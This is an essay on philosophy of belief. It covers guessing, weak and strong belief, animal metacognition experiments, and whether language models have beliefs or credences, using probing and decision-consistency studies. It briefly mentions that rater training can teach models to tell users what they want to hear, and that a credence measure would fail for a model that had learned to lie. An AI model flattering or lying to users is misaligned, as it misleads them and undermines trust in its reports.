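A cautious guesser names three schools, a bolder one names two, and the boldest names only Yale. Nobody should guess "Yale, Stanford or NYU", because replacing NYU with Harvard makes the guess more likely to be right and keeps it just as specific. If Ruth's credences are 0.7 for 1932, 0.2 for 1930 and 0.1 for 1931, she should name 1932 alone when b is above about 1.29, and hedge otherwise. Dorst and Mandelkern call this trade-off between being specific and being right broadly Jamesian, after William James.

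Their theory explains which guesses make sense, but usually more than one does. Holguín asks what makes it true that a person thinks one thing and not another. Two people might both give four horses chances of 35%, 30%, 20% and 15%, yet one thinks that the first horse will win and the other has no view. They would accept the same bets, and neither would assert that the first horse will win or make plans that depend on it. Holguín concludes that they differ in their choices, which are "pure acts of the will", like calling heads or tails before a coin lands. A person may make such a choice unconsciously. The theory doesn't imply that she can choose any answer she likes. Holguín admits being unable to believe in a god for the sake of a wager, and leaves open whether people can deliberately pick an answer they think less likely than another.

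Of these theories, Holguín's comes closest to combining an act of belief with a known risk of error. But the choice commits a person to little. On this account, someone who thinks that a horse with a 10% chance will win shouldn't assert that it will, take it for granted or accept an even bet on it. If the horse loses, her friend has no grounds for complaint. She is like a player in a guessing game, whereas Ruth's friend expects her to have got 1932 from somewhere. It is also hard to tell whether she made a choice at all. The only outward difference between the two racegoers is what they say when asked, so a sceptic might suspect that the one who names a horse makes up her answer on the spot, though Holguín insists that people answer as they do because of what they already think.

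### A stronger belief in ordinary English

Clarke (2022), in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, doubts that "I believe it's raining" tells us much about belief. Asserting that it is raining already shows that the speaker believes it, so adding "I believe" seems unnecessary. A listener looks for a reason for the addition, and often concludes that the speaker doesn't want to say outright that it is raining. The sentence can therefore sound fine because of what it suggests, even if it is literally false. Clarke compares it with a remark attributed to the congressman Thaddeus Stevens. When Lincoln asked whether a certain senator would steal, Stevens replied that the senator would not steal a red-hot stove. The remark would have served its purpose even if the senator would in fact have stolen the stove.

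The evidence from "not" is also weak. The English verb "hope" behaves like "think" in this respect, but its German counterpart *hoffen* doesn't, and that difference is not a good reason to conclude that German speakers hope more strongly. Clarke notes that Rothschild has since withdrawn the original argument and now treats the pattern as only suggestive.

Clarke's main reply is that English has many other expressions for belief. It makes sense to say that Tim suspects it is illegal to turn right at a junction but hasn't concluded that it is. We can also say that he thinks it is legal but isn't satisfied that it is. "Holds" and "maintains" work the same way. None of these expressions implies certainty, because Tim can conclude that he may turn right without being certain of it. So ordinary speakers seem to recognise a state between thinking something likely and being certain of it.

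Defenders of weak belief also recognize a stronger attitude. Goodman and Holguín (2022), in *Thinking and being sure*, contrast what people think with what they are sure of, such as their own names and birthplaces, and hold that the two bear on action in quite different ways. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which attitude to call "belief". Clarke's examples indicate that there are other attitudes besides being sure and merely thinking.

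One of those examples fits the thesis better than Ruth's "I believe" does. A medical team tells an injured player that they are satisfied he is fit to play, though only invasive tests could make them certain. They admit they could be wrong, but they take it as true that he is fit, and if he collapses on the pitch he can demand to know what satisfied them. "We believe you're fit to play" would have committed them to less. Clarke considers the objection that being satisfied is belief plus a decisive weighing of the evidence, and allows that it may be. But if it is, the thesis again covers only beliefs that come from an inquiry.

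Clarke also has doubts about belief as guessing, and illustrates them with a baseball podcast. One host asked what a promising young player would do in his first turn at bat in the major leagues. The other gave only a percentage for each possible outcome. The host who had asked guessed that the player would draw a walk, which wasn't the most likely outcome on the list. Clarke can see the sense in giving only percentages and in making a guess, as one might pick an outcome to bet on, but has trouble seeing why the guess must be the most likely outcome. Intuitions of this kind may also be less reliable than usual, because people are often bad at reasoning about probabilities.

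### Marcus's two senses of "belief"

Marcus thinks that "belief" has a weak sense and a stronger one. Suppose we say that a woman drove a long way to a restaurant because she believed it had good lamb. She may have been certain and wrong, or she may have thought it fairly likely and loved lamb enough to take the chance. In another of Marcus's examples, a defendant called Jana tells a court that she believed the gun was empty and only meant to scare the man she shot. The prosecutor asks why she didn't check again if she merely believed it. Jana answers that she had no doubt, because she had just carefully examined a gun, though it turned out to be a different one.

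Jana uses "believe" to mean being in a state that the believer can't distinguish from knowledge. Other people call this state belief when they think the believer is mistaken, or want to leave open whether she is. The prosecutor means weak belief. In that sense, Jana would have acted as if the gun were empty while thinking she didn't know that it was.

Ruth doesn't fit neatly into either. The thesis only requires her to recognise that she *may* not know the date, not to think that she doesn't know it. Marcus defines the first sense using an idea from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, that a person believes something if, for all she knows, she knows it. Read literally, this definition includes Ruth, since she can't rule out that her half memory amounts to knowledge. But Marcus describes people who believe in this sense as having no doubts, which would exclude her. If she thinks "I may or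 may not know this", she is somewhere between Jana and the prosecutor's cautious believer.

In Marcus's locked-door case, a man has checked his front door three times and knows that it is locked. Then he starts to doubt it and goes downstairs to check again, though he still thinks the door is very likely locked. The distinction is meant to explain why he goes. He now has only a weak belief, and he would have had no reason to check if he had remained in the state that felt like knowledge.

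The cliff-edge case shows how doubt differs from fear. Tweedledee and Tweedledum both want to see the view from a fenced cliff edge, but both stay back. Tweedledee has no doubt that the fence would hold him, but he can't overcome a fear of falling that he considers irrational. Tweedledum believes the fence would hold him but isn't sure. They behave identically, but only Tweedledum stays back because he recognises that his evidence is weak.

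Marcus argues that Hawthorne and colleagues can't explain this difference, because someone can meet a low standard of evidence for belief without noticing that her evidence is poor. They can reasonably answer that "He believed the fence would hold, but he wasn't sure" already mentions his uncertainty separately, so the belief needn't contain it. Marcus's cases also fit poorly with Marcus's definition, which requires a weak believer to act on what she believes. The man who goes downstairs isn't acting on his belief that the door is locked, and Tweedledum isn't acting on his belief that the fence is safe. The definition better fits Marcus's example of someone under fire who believes that the gunman has run out of bullets and decides to run for it. Perhaps a weak believer relies on a proposition for some purposes and not for others, as Ruth does when she gives her friend the date but won't order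 the plaque.

The definition of weak belief also shows why Marcus treats the other sense as fundamental. It includes a belief that one doesn't know, which is itself of the fundamental kind. If every belief were weak, Ruth's belief that she doesn't know the date would require a further belief that she doesn't know *that*, and so on without end, so at some point she must simply take something to be so. Marcus compares weak belief to a wheelie, which depends on the ability to ride a bicycle on two wheels.

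This is a strong objection to making uncertainty part of all belief, but not to treating belief as commitment. Marcus says a person who believes something understands herself to be committed to accepting what follows from it and rejecting what conflicts with it, whether or not she has doubts.

### Whether an animal can doubt

Marcus uses weak belief to argue that people and animals don't have beliefs in the same sense. Suppose a dog called Fido has lost his bone in a neighbour's garden guarded by a Rottweiler, and he stays out. His owner might say that Fido believes the bone is there but isn't sure. Marcus says this can't be weak belief, because with a dog we can't distinguish Tweedledum's kind of reluctance from Tweedledee's. Fido may be afraid, but he can't be aware that his evidence is weak, because judging that evidence falls short of knowledge requires the concept of knowledge, which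 Marcus thinks dogs lack.

Marcus then argues that because weak belief is ordinary belief with a doubt added, ordinary human belief must already be something a person could put into words and question. A dog can't do this with its beliefs. Marcus concludes that "belief" means different things in the two cases, as "tail" does in "a rat's tail" and "a toy rat's tail". Gluing a real tail onto the toy wouldn't remove the difference, and similar processes in the brains of dogs and people likewise wouldn't make their beliefs the same kind of state.

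An experimenter could test the claim about reluctance by keeping the Rottweiler where it is and varying the scent of the bone. If Fido went in when the scent was strong and stayed out when it was faint, fear alone wouldn't explain his choices. Psychologists have run similar experiments with other animals.

Smith, Jackson and Church (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*, describe the first of them, which Smith and others published in 1995. A bottlenose dolphin called Natua heard a tone on each trial. On half the trials the tone was exactly 2,100 hertz, and he had to touch a response marked "high". On the rest it was between 1,200 and 2,099 hertz, and the correct response was "low". A third response let him decline the trial, which earned no reward but took him to an easy one.

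Natua could tell apart tones that differed very little in pitch, and his threshold between "low" and "high" was about 2,080 hertz. He declined most often near 2,085 hertz, about an eighth of a semitone below the high tone, where he was most likely to make a mistake. On some trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who didn't know the pitch rated these behaviours, and their ratings for hesitancy rose and fell with pitch in the same way as how often he declined.

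Critics replied that he could have learned all this by trial and error. Suppose that "low" has earned a reward on 95% of trials at 1,950 hertz, that either answer has earned one only about half the time near 2,085 hertz, and that the third response, declining the trial, is always as attractive as a 65% chance of a reward. An animal that always chooses the most attractive response will answer at 1,950 hertz and decline near 2,085. It will decline the right trials without noticing anything about its own state of mind. Several researchers built mathematical models on this principle, and the models reproduced the animals' behavior.

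Smith and colleagues reply first that a tone at the threshold isn't a third type of tone that an animal could learn to avoid. They compare it to wondering in the shower whether the phone is ringing, when a person thinks she doesn't know, not that she has heard a special sound halfway between ringing and silence. Their second reply is that the models would also fit the choices of a human being who was obviously conscious of her doubts, so their success can't show that an animal isn't conscious of its own. Both points are fair, but they show only that Natua may have been aware of his doubts. If a model fits equally well with and without awareness, his choices don't show that he was.

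Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with rhesus monkeys is better evidence. A monkey saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a test of its memory or decline. Nothing it could see when choosing indicated whether it would pass. On some trials Hampton showed no picture, and the monkeys declined far more often, even though the delay was the same. When they chose to take the test after a long delay, they did well. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review of this research, reports that later experiments confirmed the pattern. In 2006 Smith and others found that monkeys still declined difficult trials when they got no immediate feedback, which would have made it hard to learn which stimuli to avoid.

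These monkeys seem to have responded to the state of their own memories. That undermines Marcus's claim that nothing could separate an animal's reluctance on poor grounds from fear, because blank trials were no more frightening than the rest. But their behaviour doesn't show that a monkey thinks "I don't know which picture it was". Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, distinguish two kinds of metacognition, or monitoring of one's own thinking. In procedural metacognition, an animal follows a simple rule, such as "if it's hard to remember, look for more information", without representing the rule to itself. In declarative metacognition, it represents the rule explicitly. A monkey that declines whenever no picture comes to mind needs only the procedural kind, not Marcus's concept of knowledge.

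Smith and colleagues argue that a task at the limit of perception requires a higher level of decision-making, which in humans we would call explicit and conscious, but they do not assert that Natua was in conscious turmoil. They also report that the dispute over trial-and-error learning has largely given way to a consensus that some animals share some aspects of human metacognition, though they took part in that dispute themselves.

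### Wavering without being taught to

Animals usually need many hundreds of trials to learn to use the third response well, according to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*. Hesitation that nobody has trained is therefore useful evidence. Allritz and colleagues taught three chimpanzees to touch five pictures on a screen in a fixed order. They then showed two of the pictures at a time, and the chimpanzee had to touch the earlier one first. It had no button for declining and got no reward for hesitating. Pairs are harder when the two pictures are close together in the order or come late in it. All three chimpanzees moved a hand back and forth between the pictures more often on harder pairs, although they made few mistakes on any of them.

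People waver too. Allritz and colleagues cite an analysis of 4,089 participants from 76 datasets, in which those who took longer to answer reported less confidence. The average correlation was only −0.24. Its square is about 0.06, so differences in response time account for roughly 6% of the variation in confidence. A long pause is therefore weak evidence that a person has doubts, and even weaker evidence that she has judged her reasons to be poor.

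### Three things called hesitation

Marcus and the psychologists disagree partly about which of three things counts as hesitation. The first is divided confidence, as when Ruth's credence is 0.7 for 1932 and 0.3 for other years. The second is behaviour that delays or avoids an answer, such as pausing, wavering between two dates or leaving a quiz answer blank. The third is a judgement about her own grounds, the thought that a half memory may not be enough to go on.

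Each of them can occur without the others. Ruth can say "1932" at once with a credence of only 0.7. Tweedledee holds back although he has no doubts about the fence. An eyewitness might feel no uncertainty about whose face she saw, but judge that she doesn't know because she has read enough about mistaken identifications.

Hawthorne and colleagues, Holguín, and Dorst and Mandelkern allow a believer to have divided confidence, but they don't require her to delay or to assess her grounds. Marcus holds that weak belief requires a judgement about one's grounds, but that the fundamental kind of belief doesn't require divided confidence, delay or such a judgement. Smith and colleagues, like Allritz and colleagues, measure delay and opting out in animals, and treat both as signs of an inner conflict that an animal may or may not be able to reflect on.

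The thesis requires the judgement because Ruth has to recognise that she may not know the date, and neither a credence of 0.7 nor a pause amounts to recognising it. Defining hesitation as holding back because one's grounds may be insufficient is ambiguous, since "because" can introduce either a cause or a reason. Poor memory caused Hampton's monkeys to decline, whereas Tweedledum's reason for holding back was that he took his evidence to be poor.

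Opting out is also the wrong behaviour to look for, since an animal that declines a trial, or a language model that declines a question, hasn't taken a position. Ruth answers despite her doubts. In the closest animal task, monkeys answer first and then bet on whether they were right. They tend to bet more when they are more likely to be right. A monkey that answers and then makes a small bet has done something like saying "1932, I believe". It has taken a position and marked it as doubtful, although nobody can ask it for its reasons.

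## The case that language models believe without any act of commitment

If a monkey answers and then makes a small bet, many philosophers would say that it believes its answer, even though it can't give reasons for the answer or the bet. On their accounts, belief depends on what a creature is disposed to do, how well an observer can predict its behavior, or what its internal states represent, none of which requires the creature to commit itself to anything. If one of these accounts is right, a language model could have beliefs even if other philosophers are right that it can't commit itself to a proposition.

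### Belief with an asterisk

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. An extravert is someone disposed to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever brain mechanism produces the pattern. Similarly, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to say so if asked, to refuse to wear them, and to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them. These dispositions hold only other things being equal, since she may keep quiet if the friend is proud of his purchase. On this view, the belief is just the pattern of dispositions, so there needn't have been a moment when she took it as true that plaid dungarees are hideous.

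Ruth would say 1932 if asked and would be surprised to see 1930 on a plaque, but she won't order a plaque herself. Schwitzgebel treats mixed patterns like hers as in-between cases, where there may be no definite answer to whether the person believes.

One of Schwitzgebel's arguments is practical. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a completely different internal structure. A purist would say Jordan only "schmelieves" it. But anyone buying them birthday presents would want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common. That word would be more useful than either "schmelieve" or the purist's "believe", and Schwitzgebel suggests that it is what people meant, or should have meant, by "believe" all along.

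The argument assumes that people attribute beliefs in order to know what others will do, think and feel. People also attribute beliefs to hold each other to what those beliefs imply, as Ada did when she told Beth that her beliefs implied the butler's guilt. If Jordan would answer such a challenge just as Trina would, a defender of commitment can say that both of them believe. The disagreement is about cases where the dispositions are present but nobody is answerable for them.

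For Schwitzgebel, the dispositions relevant to belief include conscious experiences, such as surprise, doubt and inner speech. A being with no experiences would be a borderline believer at best. Whether language models believe therefore depends on whether they are conscious, and Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about that for a long time. In the meantime, people will want to talk about what models think and know, so he defines "belief*", which requires only the behavioural dispositions and whatever cognitive dispositions can be defined in terms of them. A model believes* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it consistently gives that answer when asked and frequently produces text that fits it when the fact is relevant to another question, such as which element lies between them. Schwitzgebel adds that people might forget the asterisk and just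 say "belief", which he would consider forgivable.

This approach handles random sampling well. If a model answers "1932" in seven conversations out of ten, the answer in any one of them manifests a disposition, and the approach judges belief by that disposition. If a prompt asks for the answer of a schoolboy who gets every date wrong, the model's wrong answer can be excused in the same way as the tactful silence about the dungarees. But a model's answers can also change with the wording of a question or when a user pushes back. The more of these changes have to be excused, the less is left of the pattern that was supposed to be the belief.

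### What an interpreter would attribute

Interpretationists, including Dennett and Donald Davidson, explain belief in terms of how we make sense of behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a version from Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if an observer can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

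We have to attribute beliefs and desires together. If Ruth prints 1932 on her quiz sheet, an observer could suppose that she believes the date is right and wants to be accurate, or that she believes the right date is 1930 and wants to mislead the contestants. Only her other actions can show which explanation is correct. The same is true of a model that outputs "1932", which might be informing its user or completing a text in which that date is likely to appear.

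In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers says that a system "quasi-believes" a proposition if its behaviour makes it interpretable as believing it. The term lets researchers describe models without first settling whether belief requires anything more. Someone who thinks it requires experience or commitment can agree that a model quasi-believes the bridge opened in 1932 but deny that the model believes it. Anyone who thinks interpretability is enough for belief can drop the "quasi".

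In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) claim that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations. For example, when a user asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". They argue that anything that reliably gives correct answers about a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows things also believes them.

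Cappelen and Dever treat answering questions as evidence of a mind, not as all there is to having one. They compare this evidence to finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could be innocent, but that bare possibility is no reason to doubt that he did it. In their view, thought experiments about mindless systems that talk like people show only that the evidence could mislead, which was already known. A sceptic has to identify something that such systems lack, show that belief requires it, and show that ChatGPT lacks it too.

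Cappelen and Dever also say that people are extremely good at detecting minds, and if pressed would put the success rate well above 99%. People hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. That record is less reassuring when applied to language models, which, unlike refrigerators, are trained on human conversation. The closest test case is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed a few simple rules, and Cappelen and Dever point out that it fooled people only briefly. But ELIZA's limits showed within a few exchanges, while current models can keep a conversation going for hours whether or not they have minds, so a long conversation is weaker evidence of a mind than it used to be.

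Cappelen and Dever offer a rough model of how ChatGPT forms beliefs, which they call "Saying-to-Believing". On this model, ChatGPT believes something because it is inclined to say it, and the inclination comes from its training. They add that the inclination may also be ChatGPT's evidence for the belief. A fluent speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical just from how it strikes her, and she is entitled to trust that impression because years of exposure to the language produced it. Perhaps training similarly entitles a model to rely on its inclination to continue a sentence with "1932".

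The inclination serves as both the half memory and the taking of it as true, which leaves no room for assent. But a model writing a novel is inclined to produce many false sentences, and it would be odd to say that it believes them. Cappelen and Dever therefore need to count only what a model is inclined to assert, and the difference between asserting a sentence and merely producing it is what set Ruth apart from Robin with her worksheet. They do think that ChatGPT makes real assertions. If assertion involves commitment, their account of belief may depend on commitment too.

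### From information to belief

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein start from existing theories of the mind and check whether language models meet each theory's conditions. They ask separately whether models represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act, because nearly every theory of belief requires some combination of representation and dispositions.

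Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence on the first question is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models produce, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from training, which is a selective process. Each is a condition that some theory places on mental representation.

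Goldstein and Levinstein reach no firm conclusion on the second question. A belief is supposed to combine with desires to produce action, so a model's outputs would have to be stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests something of this kind, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think the data are decisive, so they claim much less than Cappelen and Dever.

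In *Are language models rational?*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists grant that models represent the world and ask what would make a representation a belief. Carrying information isn't enough, because tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but snow has no beliefs. Representing something isn't enough either, because a belief, unlike something imagined, is defective if it is false.

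Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states of a model that has only been through the first phase of training don't meet this condition. The function of these states is to help predict how text continues. If most of the training text gives the wrong date for the bridge, a state that represents the wrong date performs that function perfectly. This holds even if the network builds an elaborate model of the world to predict text, because a false but simpler model might predict the text just as well. True representations would then help the network predict text, but a state wouldn't be defective just because it was false.

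The second phase can change this. When raters reward truthful answers, training adjusts the network's states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, so truth becomes part of their function. Hofweber and colleagues describe other ways to give the states this function. Developers could connect a model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or train it on text that they chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't give the states a new function.

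Singh also holds that a representation becomes a belief when truth is its standard, but thinks the believer imposes that standard by an exercise of will. According to *Are language models rational?*, developers impose it through training, and the model doesn't have to do anything. If that is enough, a state can have the norm that Singh uses commitment to explain even if no one has committed to it.

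Being designed for accuracy may not be enough for belief, since manufacturers also design thermometers to be accurate, and one that gives a false reading is defective. Hofweber and colleagues can say that a thermometer doesn't represent anything in the full sense, but then their argument depends mostly on whether language models do, a question they set aside. They also concede that raters reward what the raters themselves believe to be true. As Herrmann and Levinstein noted, this training teaches models to tell users what they want to hear, so the standard a model acquires might be approval rather than truth.

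The first phase may not leave truth out after all. Levinstein and Herrmann observe in an earlier post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, that tracking the truth can serve other goals. Evolution favoured accurate perception because it helped animals survive and reproduce, but we would still call a person's false belief about a cliff edge incorrect, even if it helped her have children. If a state can acquire truth as its standard by being useful for survival, it is hard to see why it couldn't do so by being useful for predicting text.

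### Four tests for an internal belief

Suppose that a probe finds a pattern of internal activity that differs between true and false statements. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for treating such a pattern as a belief:

- *Accuracy.* The pattern should mostly be right about subjects on which the model could be expected to know the answer.
- *Coherence.* The values it gives to related statements should fit together. If "the bridge opened in 1932" gets 0.7, "the bridge did not open in 1932" should get about 0.3.
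- *Uniformity.* The same pattern should mark truth across different subjects, whether bridges or birds.
- *Use.* The model should rely on the pattern, together with its other information, in working out what to output.

The use requirement excludes information that is present in a network but that the network does not use. The uniformity requirement matters because researchers want to learn what a model believes where nobody knows the right answer. They can train a probe only on statements whose truth they already know, so the method is of little help unless the pattern carries over to other subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein found some weak evidence against uniformity.

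Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four criteria. They trained simple probes on the main stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer, and on individual heads of the attention mechanism. Large models did well on accuracy and use. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that stayed consistent across subjects, a more favorable result for uniformity than the earlier evidence. The results for individual heads were particularly encouraging. Coherence was only moderate, as measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes on datasets they weren't trained on.

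The result on coherence may mean that the models' states don't quite fit together, or that they do and the probes measure them imperfectly. Even the first wouldn't show that models have no beliefs, because people's beliefs, like Beth's about the butler, don't always fit together either. But Beth could see the conflict when Ada pointed it out, and a probe can't show whether a model would.

Cappelen and Dever argue that probes can't settle the matter, because finding a representation inside a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for crediting it with a thought. A speaker can follow the rules of grammar even if her brain normally produces sentences by rough shortcuts that long correction has brought into line with the rules. A brain scan taken as she spoke would show only the shortcuts. And if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, you still wouldn't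 be thinking about Argentina. Friedman and Duede also favour behaviour over probes as a guide to what models believe.

The Argentina example is a weaker objection to probes when researchers also test whether the model uses what the probe finds. We wouldn't expect stimulating those neurons to change what you say about South America, but pushing a model's activity along the directions that Mendozza and Søgaard found reliably changed its behaviour. This is good evidence that the network does something with the pattern, though the evidence is again behavioural.

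### How to measure a model's confidence

Hofweber and colleagues need no probe for their account of credence. They start from the probabilities a model gives to possible replies when asked "Is it the case that *p*?" Let as(*p*) be the total probability of all replies that assent, such as "yes", "indeed" and "I couldn't agree more", and let ds(*p*) be the total for those that dissent. The model's credence in *p* is then

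cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

They call this link between probabilities and credence the Minimal Assent Connection. Suppose a model is asked whether the bridge opened in 1932. "Yes" gets a probability of 0.35, other ways of agreeing get 0.07, and all the ways of disagreeing get 0.18. The remaining 0.40 goes to evasive replies, such as saying that an AI model can't discuss the matter. The model's credence is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18), or 0.7. Dividing by the total for agreement and disagreement keeps the evasive replies from lowering the credence.

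This assent is minimal. The Stoics thought the mind gives or withholds assent, but here the model has its credence before it produces a word, and would have the same credence if the sampling procedure picked "no".

The definition doesn't guarantee that a model's credences in *p* and in its negation add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues treat adding up to 1 as a norm for models that aim at truth, and support it with a result that the philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the bridge opened in 1932 and 0.5 that it didn't. Its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances from the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. If the bridge opened in 1932, that is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and if it didn't, it is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. Joyce showed that whenever credences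 break the rules of probability, some other credences are more accurate in every possible case. Training a model only to predict contradictory text doesn't favor this improvement.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) consider and reject a formula of the same form. The formula rightly ignores irrelevant replies such as "triangle", but it also ignores "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which express real attitudes to the question. Hofweber and colleagues leave such hedges out on purpose, so that they can ask separately whether a model's hedges match its credences. That aim is reasonable, but the formula can then assign a high credence to a model that almost always declines to take a side. If a model replies "I'm not sure" with a probability of 0.99, "yes" with 0.0099 and "no" with 0.0001, the formula gives it a credence of 0.99.

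Keeling and Street also note that the probabilities differ between "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and that there is no reason to treat either wording as the right one. A researcher can instead ask a model to state its confidence as a number, but the reply depends partly on chance because it is sampled. She can also ask the question 100 times and count the answers, but the result then depends on the temperature and on whether the software discards unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training and discarding nothing. Even then, they say, no one has explained why the spread of answers should reflect a degree of confidence. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that even if models do have them, most reported figures could be wrong.

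Hofweber and colleagues also say that their measure captures only "revealed belief", meaning what a model's answers show, and that it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

### Sixteen answers and one number

Smolin and Wilder treat a model's degree of belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. They ask whether a single number can account for many different answers about the same case.

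The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model saw a patient's medical and demographic profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it saw part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the werewolves among them, and the unknown was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it saw the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

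Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 16 prompts about every case. In three, they asked how likely the event was, to be answered with a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by choosing among ranges of probability. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these contained only that question. Four added an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was above a given threshold, four offered bets, and four specified how much worse it would be to miss the disease than to screen a healthy person. Smolin and Wilder matched these last three versions so that an agent who maximised the average result would make the same decision in all three. For example, a model whose degree of belief that a patient has the disease is 0.15 should decide as follows.

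| Threshold for screening | Points won on the matching bet if the patient has the disease (1 lost if not) | Average value of the bet at 0.15 | Consistent decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2.00 | Screen, and accept the bet |
| 10% | 9 | 0.50 | Screen, and accept the bet |
| 20% | 4 | −0.25 | Don't screen, and decline |
| 33.3% | 2 | −0.55 | Don't screen, and decline |

Real answers are noisier than this, so Smolin and Wilder assumed only that the chance of a positive decision rises with the degree of belief *z*. For each decision prompt they fitted the equation

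log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where *P* is the probability of a positive decision and *b* is greater than 0. A large *b* means that the model switches sharply from no to yes at some threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and *z* is 0.3, a model with *b* = 1 will recommend screening about 63% of the time, and one with *b* = 5 about 94% of the time.

They fitted these equations on some of the cases and tested them on others. For each test case they inferred *z* from the probability reports and used it to predict the decisions, and also did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Allowing two hidden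 numbers per case, or more flexible curves, didn't improve the predictions.

For the strongest models, equations fitted on two ways of presenting a decision also predicted answers for the third, and equations fitted on two domains predicted answers in the third. The weaker models' answers were much harder to predict this way. Weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow a threshold. The strongest models showed hardly any such effect and came closest to the thresholds in their instructions. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that the weaker models have no beliefs. Those models' answers still rose and fell with a common quantity, but that quantity didn't behave much like a probability.

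*Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models' consistency separately from their knowledge by using multiple-choice questions on which any option could count as correct. Larger size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further training on code and mathematics did. That training also led to more logical failures, so a model can become more consistent in one sense and less so in another. The result about size is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding, because they ordered their models by general capability, which reflects training as well as size.

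The results partly answer Keeling and Street. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so a report that is partly a matter of chance can still be informative. The results don't settle Keeling and Street's question of whether there is a mental state behind the numbers. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

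Ramsey, though, would have recognised the method, since he measured the walker's credence by what she would do at the crossroads. On a view like his, or on interpretationism, it is hard to deny that the strongest models have degrees of belief about kidney disease, at least in single decisions like these. But passing the test doesn't show that a model is committed to anything. A hospital could write a short program that calculates each patient's risk from a formula and compares it with whatever threshold it receives. The program would pass almost perfectly, and it would be no more committed to a diagnosis than Ruth was to 1932 when she only compared 0.7 with 0.75. An interpretationist can say that the program has very few beliefs because it deals with only one kind of question, but dealing with more kinds wouldn't by itself turn its estimates into commitments.

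The prompts were also separate, so a model that recommended screening a patient under one prompt had no record of that recommendation under the next. Its answers agreed because the same network had processed the same profile, and giving one answer could not commit the model to another.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a probability. They then asked for one five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers after the same reasoning also usually predicted each other better than answers after different reasoning. So instances of one model can form different degrees of belief about the same patient, even with the same weights and evidence.

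A doctor who put a patient's risk at 15% in the morning and 30% in the afternoon, with no new test results, should explain the change to her colleagues. When two instances of a language model give those two estimates, neither has revised its own, and neither has a record of the other's to explain.

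## The case that language models cannot commit to a proposition

A doctor who doubles her estimate of a patient's risk has to explain the change because both estimates were hers. Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that a language model can't be answerable for its estimates in this way. Some of their arguments would apply to any machine, while others apply only to how developers build and run models now.

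In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, separated the bare model, which is only an architecture and its trained parameters, from the dialogue system built around it. He argued that the bare model doesn't really know anything, because it predicts sequences of words. A simple dialogue system doesn't share people's world, so it can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways they do. It would be no use, for example, asking it whether the pot on the stove is full of water.

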